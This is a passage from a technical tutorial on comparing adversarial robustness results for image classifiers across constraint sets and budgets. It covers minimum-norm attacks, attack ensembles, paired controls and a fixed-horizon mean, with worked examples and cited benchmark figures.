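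Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the average gap, across budgets, between each one's curve and the best result any model in the pool achieves at that budget. This avoids picking one budget, but two models whose curves cross can get similar scores even though each is more robust at different budgets. A model's score can also change when another model is added to the pool.

Adding a restriction to a norm budget can also reorder models. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested six ImageNet models from RobustBench at an L∞ budget of 16/255. They then added a limit on how far a perturbation may move an image towards training images of other classes. This limit is meant to exclude changes that alter the true label.

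| Model | Robust accuracy, L∞ only | Robust accuracy, with the added limit |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Every model's robust accuracy rises, as it should when a constraint set shrinks. ConvNeXt-L stays first, but XCiT-L12 gains 13 points and moves from last place to fifth. It also stays ahead of ViT-S-ConvStem under two variants of the limit, one that considers only the main object in the image and another that accounts for how similar the classes are.

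The attack method limits the evidence for this reversal. Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack under the L∞ budget alone, then projected the results into the smaller set. Like Shirian and colleagues' clipped attacks, this can miss adversarial examples that a search inside the set would find. XCiT-L12 may have gained more because its adversarial examples were more likely to stop working after projection, rather than because fewer exist in the smaller set.

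Broad differences between kinds of training seem more stable across constraint sets than the exact ranking of models. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compares neural networks that researchers use as models of the brain. Their ranking by sensitivity to attack differed slightly between L2 and L∞, but the networks trained for robustness were less sensitive than the standard ones under both norms. This agrees with Risse and colleagues' table, where standard training came last at every budget.

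### When a single-budget ranking is the right one

If the application determines the constraint set, only the result under that set matters. Suppose a sensor's design prevents an attacker from changing any reading by more than 4 units. Under that limit, model Q from the opening example fails on 40% of inputs and model P fails on all of them. P's advantage at a budget of 2 is irrelevant if attackers can always use the full 4.

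A single budget also ranks models correctly if their curves don't cross anywhere in the plausible range, but showing this requires results at more than one budget. The range has an upper limit because a large enough perturbation turns an input into a real example of another class. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between images with different labels and found 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. A classifier can't be robust on both images of such a pair once the budget reaches half the distance between them, since the image midway is then within reach of both. For the traffic signs, that happens at about 9/255, so a ranking at 16/255 would partly favor models that ignore real differences between signs.

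If we don't know the attacker's budget but can estimate how likely each value is, we can weight the attack success rates by those probabilities. Suppose the budget is 2 with probability q and 4 otherwise. The attacker's expected success rate is 1 − q against P and 40% against Q, whose rate is the same at either budget, so P is the better choice only if q is above 0.6.

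## How should results under different constraint sets be compared?

Researchers can compare constraint sets fairly by attacking the same inputs under each set and recording the distance the attacker needed for each input, including failed attacks in the results. The success rate doesn't include the distances, and the mean distance of successful attacks leaves out the failures.

### A procedure and the errors it prevents

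1. Fix the inputs and the denominator before any attack runs. Otherwise a model can improve its score by mislabelling difficult inputs beforehand, because they drop out of the test. Denominators vary even within one paper. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide robust accuracy by all test inputs, the success rate of an ordinary attack by the correctly labelled inputs, and the success rate of an attack aimed at one chosen label by all inputs again. For constraint sets on one model, either denominator will do if it stays the same. For different models, it is safer to count every test input and give those that the model mislabels from the start a distance of zero.

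2. Write out the full constraint set: the norm and budget, the valid ranges, any frozen features and any rules. Without this, two papers may test different attackers under the same name. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims to withstand L2 perturbations up to 1.5. An adversarial example found under an L∞ limit of 0.1 is worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute that claim. Choose one norm for measuring distance under all the sets, too.

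3. Run a new search for each set, with the rules inside the search. Trimming old perturbations to fit a new set makes the set look more protective than it is, as clipping did in the capped L1 tests. Then check that more effort doesn't change the comparison. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, Shirian and colleagues ran APGD-L1 five times per image instead of once. The success rate rose from 95.58% to 98.08% without a cap and from 91.81% to 93.94% with one, so the gap between the two sets barely moved (3.8 points before, 4.1 after).

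4. For every input, record the size of the smallest successful perturbation, or record a failure. This keeps the protected inputs from vanishing out of the average. If one set lies inside the other, any perturbation found in the smaller set also counts for the larger one, so copy it across wherever it is shorter. That removes the false impression that a restriction has helped the attacker.

5. Plot the share of inputs that withstand the attack at every budget. A single budget can favour either of two models whose curves cross.

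### Curves from one run or from many

Attacks differ in how much work the robustness curve takes. *AttackBench* (2024) contrasts fixed-budget attacks, which look for the worst perturbation within a given size, with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that works:

$$\text{fixed budget:}\quad \max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

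$$\text{minimum norm:}\quad \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)\ne y$$

In both problems, δ must also obey any other rules in S(x). Projected gradient descent is a fixed-budget attack.

One run of a perfect minimum-norm attack on the earlier ten inputs returns the distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15. The success rate at any budget is the share of distances no larger than that budget, such as 40% at a budget of 5. A fixed-budget attack at 8 returns only seven successes and three failures, so measuring the success rate at 5 requires another run.

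Carlini et al. and Dong et al. both suggest saving runs with a binary search on each input. If the attack works at a budget of 8, the next run uses 4; if it fails there, the next uses 6. Four runs narrow the distance to a sixteenth of the starting range. This method assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one, which a real search doesn't guarantee.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) turns projected gradient descent into a minimum-norm attack, called FMN, by letting the budget change during the search. Shirian and colleagues used the L1 version of FMN.

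1. Until the attack has found an adversarial example, it estimates the boundary distance as if the classifier were linear. It divides the margin (the score of the true label minus the highest other score) by the dual norm of the margin's gradient, and adds the result to the current perturbation size to get the new budget.
2. It takes a gradient step and projects the result onto the current budget.
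3. If the label has changed, it lowers the budget by a small fraction. If the label has changed back, it raises the budget by a small fraction.
4. It repeats these steps with smaller and smaller fractions, and returns the smallest successful perturbation it has seen.

With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 4, the first budget is 0.5. If the label changes at that budget, and the budget is then reduced by 5%, the next one is 0.475. The search repeatedly crosses the decision boundary and moves along it until no small change shortens the perturbation, though another part of the boundary may still be closer to the original input.

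Every distance an attack finds is therefore only an upper bound on the true distance. A successful perturbation of size 0.6 proves that the true distance is at most 0.6, but it could still be 0.3. As a result, the measured robust accuracy curve can lie above the true curve but never below it.

An attack gives only an upper bound on the true minimum distance to an adversarial example, so the difference between results under two constraint sets does not bound the difference between the true distances. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.6 without a constraint and 0.8 with it. The true distance could be 0.5 in both cases, and the gap of 0.2 would arise entirely because the attack searches less effectively under the constraint. A certified radius for the same constraint set, where one exists, helps because it gives a lower bound on the true distance.

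### What the 2019 guidelines asked for

Most of this advice comes from the guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019. They asked researchers to state a precise threat model, plot accuracy against budget, and double the number of attack steps to check that the success rate doesn't rise. They also asked them to report results for each input. Suppose that, in a test on ten inputs, one attack fools the model on inputs 1 to 6 and another on inputs 4 to 9. Each attack succeeds on 60% of the inputs, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 90%.

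Some checks can catch impossible results. An L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget. An attack without a budget should eventually succeed on every input, because it can replace the image with one from another class.

That last check can mislead under other constraint sets. If the attacker can't change certain features, some inputs may have an infinite constrained distance, so the success rate can level off below 100% even for a perfect attack. A plateau is a reason to examine the search, but it doesn't prove that the search is broken.

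The guidelines give less help with comparisons across constraint sets, because they require defences to be compared under the same threat model. Carlini and colleagues also warn against following their checklist mechanically. They say that a useless defence could pass every item and that some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

Dong and colleagues later added a second curve that plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries, to show whether a search had levelled off. Shirian and colleagues enforced a new constraint inside existing attacks and added controls for comparing the results. *AttackBench* addressed how far a given attack falls short of the best one available, a question the 2019 checks leave open.

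### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

*AttackBench* runs many attacks on each input and keeps the smallest distance that any of them finds. The resulting curve is the attack frontier. The benchmark then gives each attack an optimality index based on areas under robust accuracy curves:

$$\text{index} = \frac{A_0\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{attack}}}{A_0\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{frontier}}}$$

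A₀ is the accuracy before any attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 100% if it matches the frontier at every budget.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used this index to build ensembles of attacks that work well together. Their pool had seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that adapts its own budget, plus runs from random starting points and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. A greedy algorithm started with no attacks and repeatedly allocated queries (single forward or backward passes through the network) to the attack that raised the average index most per query. It produced ensembles at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the one before it.

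They tested 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They used 17 of the defences to choose the attacks and kept the other 13 for testing. The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13. The standard L∞ budgets are RobustBench's. The standard L2 budgets are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet, and the L1 budgets are 12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet.

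| Norm | Average index, 4,000 → 12,000 queries | Index at least as high as AutoAttack's, 12,000 queries | Robust accuracy at least as low at the standard budget, 12,000 queries | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% → 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 98.83% → 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 99.29% → 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

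Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The ensembles had their largest advantage over AutoAttack in L2, where one ImageNet defence's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5% under an ensemble. In L∞, AutoAttack stayed slightly ahead at the standard budget. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, between 192 and 7,006 across the three norms, but each of its runs covers only one budget.

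Comparing whole curves is slightly less fair than comparing results at one budget. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Any error from this interpolation affects only AutoAttack's index.

An attack's index can also be near 100% when its distances are inaccurate. If an attack overestimates each distance in the ten-input example by 10%, its index is 93.5%. If the farthest input's distance is 100 instead of 15, the same 10% errors give 99.4%, because the area now extends to 100 and the other nine inputs hardly affect it. The index is better for ranking attacks than for judging how accurate their distances are.

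Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established defence's curve after 12,000, the researcher can stop, because more queries can only lower the new curve further. They give an L∞ example and conclude that the new defence is less robust at every budget. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound on its robustness, and a better attack might lower that curve by more than it lowers the new one's.

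The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool. All of these attacks use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles can't fairly test defences that hide their gradients or contain steps that have no gradient. The ensembles also cover only norm budgets and valid pixel ranges. A study of loan records or network flows would need a pool of attacks that obey the rules of that domain.

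### Comparing the same inputs or the same amount of change

Better attacks don't fix an average whose membership changes. One control is to average only over inputs that the attacker fools under both constraint sets. Shirian and colleagues did this when they compared LPIPS, the learned measure of visible difference, for capped and uncapped attacks on ResNet-50. For APGD-L1, the median LPIPS fell from 0.0155 without a cap to 0.0049 with one, a drop of 0.0106. Among images attacked successfully both ways, the median drop per image was 0.0105, so selection explains little of the change. For FMN-L1 the two figures were 0.0016 and 0.0012, which leaves more room for selection. (Even for one fixed group, though, a median of differences need not equal a difference of medians.)

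This control leaves out the inputs that the tighter constraint protected. When the budget for the ten inputs falls from 8 to 4, the attack succeeds under both budgets only on the inputs at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their mean stays at 2.5 because their distances haven't changed. But the mean would also stay the same if a constraint protected nine inputs and left the tenth alone.

The paired mean therefore needs four counts beside it: the number of inputs on which the attack succeeds under both constraint sets, only the first, only the second, and neither. In Shirian and colleagues' repeated test on 700 ImageNet images, only the 22 images with different outcomes show which search did better. The attack succeeded on 18 of them only with the cap and on four only without it. If the two searches were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

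The other control matches the size of the perturbations. Two attacks with the same budget may use different amounts of it, so a capped perturbation might have smaller peaks only because it is smaller overall. For each successful capped perturbation, Shirian and colleagues measured its L1 size and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as the budget. The capped perturbations were still more spread out, so the cap had not just made them smaller.

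Matching also omits every image that the cap protected, because it starts from the capped attack's successes. The matched uncapped APGD-L1 attack succeeded on 99.29% of the CIFAR-10 images it was given, but that isn't a success rate for the whole test set. On ImageNet it failed on about 20 of 656 images. Those failures must come from the search, since the uncapped attacker could also have used the capped perturbation that set the budget.

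Matching also can't show whether the constraint forced the attacker to use a larger perturbation, because it deliberately makes the two perturbation sizes equal. It suits questions about the shape or visibility of a perturbation.

### A mean that keeps the failures

The fixed-horizon mean summarizes distance without dropping any inputs. Choose a cap h, called the horizon, and count every distance above it, and every failure, as h:

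$$H_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\big(d_S(x_i),\,h\big)$$

Unlike the mean distance of successes, it cannot fall when the attacker loses options. Suppose S₁(x) lies inside S₂(x) for every input. Then d_{S₁}(x) ≥ d_{S₂}(x), as for any nested sets, with infinity allowed on either side. Capping both distances at h keeps them in that order:

$$\min\big(d_{S_1}(x_i),h\big)\ \ge\ \min\big(d_{S_2}(x_i),h\big)\quad\text{for every } i$$

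Averaging over the same N inputs gives H_{S₁} ≥ H_{S₂}.

The proof uses true distances. Measured distances can break the order if the search in the larger set misses a shorter perturbation found in the smaller set. Copying that perturbation into the larger set's results, as in step 4, restores the order.

For the ten inputs with a horizon of 8, the three conditions compare as follows:

- At a budget of 8, the capped distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, plus three more 8s, so the mean is 55/10 = 5.5.
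- With the budget halved to 4, they are 1, 2, 3 and 4, plus six 8s, so the mean is 58/10 = 5.8.
- With all distances doubled and the budget still 8, they are 2, 4, 6 and 8, plus six 8s, so the mean is 68/10 = 6.8.

The horizon has to stay at 8 when the budget changes. If each failure were counted as the current budget instead, halving the budget to 4 would give a mean of (10 + 6 × 4)/10 = 3.4, and the model would again look worse against a weaker attacker.

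If no successful perturbation is larger than h, a reader can calculate the fixed-horizon mean from two published figures, the success rate s and the mean distance of successes m:

$$H = s\,m + (1-s)\,h$$

Assuming no successful perturbation in Zhang and colleagues' 20-step DDN attack on digits was larger than 3, a horizon of 3 gives 0.82 × 1.40 + 0.18 × 3 = 1.69 for the undefended network and 0.51 × 1.28 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.12 for the defended one. The defended network now has the higher value, which agrees with the result of the 100-step attack.

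The fixed-horizon mean also equals the area from 0 to h under the robustness curve, which plots the share of inputs that withstand the attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar area but ends it where accuracy falls below the lowest useful level. This suits a system that nobody would run at 30% accuracy. But with the ten inputs and a budget of 4, robust accuracy never falls below 60%, so a threshold of 50% would give the area no end point, a problem that a fixed horizon avoids.

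Researchers should choose the horizon before seeing the results and base it on the application, for example by using the largest change that preserves the true label. When two models' curves cross, the choice of horizon can determine which model scores higher. For models P and Q from the previous section, P has the higher fixed-horizon mean at a horizon of 4 (3.0 against 2.8), and Q has the higher mean at a horizon of 10 (5.8 against 3.0).

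### A results table for the three conditions

This table has the information needed to compare the three conditions. Common successes are inputs on which the attacker also fools the model at a budget of 8 with no other constraint.

| | Budget 8 | Budget 4 | Budget 8, distances doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs attacked | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Success rate | 70% | 40% | 40% |
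| Share of inputs fooled within 2, 4 and 8 | 20%, 40%, 70% | 20%, 40%, 40% | 10%, 20%, 40% |
| Mean distance of successes | 4.43 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Common successes | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Their mean distance, at budget 8 → in this condition | 4.43 → 4.43 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 2.5 → 5.0 |
| Fixed-horizon mean, h = 8 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The first thing to compare is the number of inputs, because the other rows are comparable only if it is the same in every column. The success rate is 40% in both restricted conditions, so only the shares of inputs fooled within distances of 2, 4 and 8 distinguish them. Halving the budget leaves the curve of these shares unchanged up to 4 and flat after that, while doubling the distances lowers it at all three points.

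The common successes are the same four inputs in both restricted conditions. Their mean distance stays at 2.5 when the budget is halved but rises to 5.0 when the distances double, so the attacker has to move the inputs farther only in the second case.

The fixed-horizon mean combines the two effects. Halving the budget raises it by 0.3, because the inputs at 6 and 7 now count as 8. Doubling the distances raises it by 1.3, of which 0.3 comes from those same two inputs and 1.0 from the four that the attacker can still fool.
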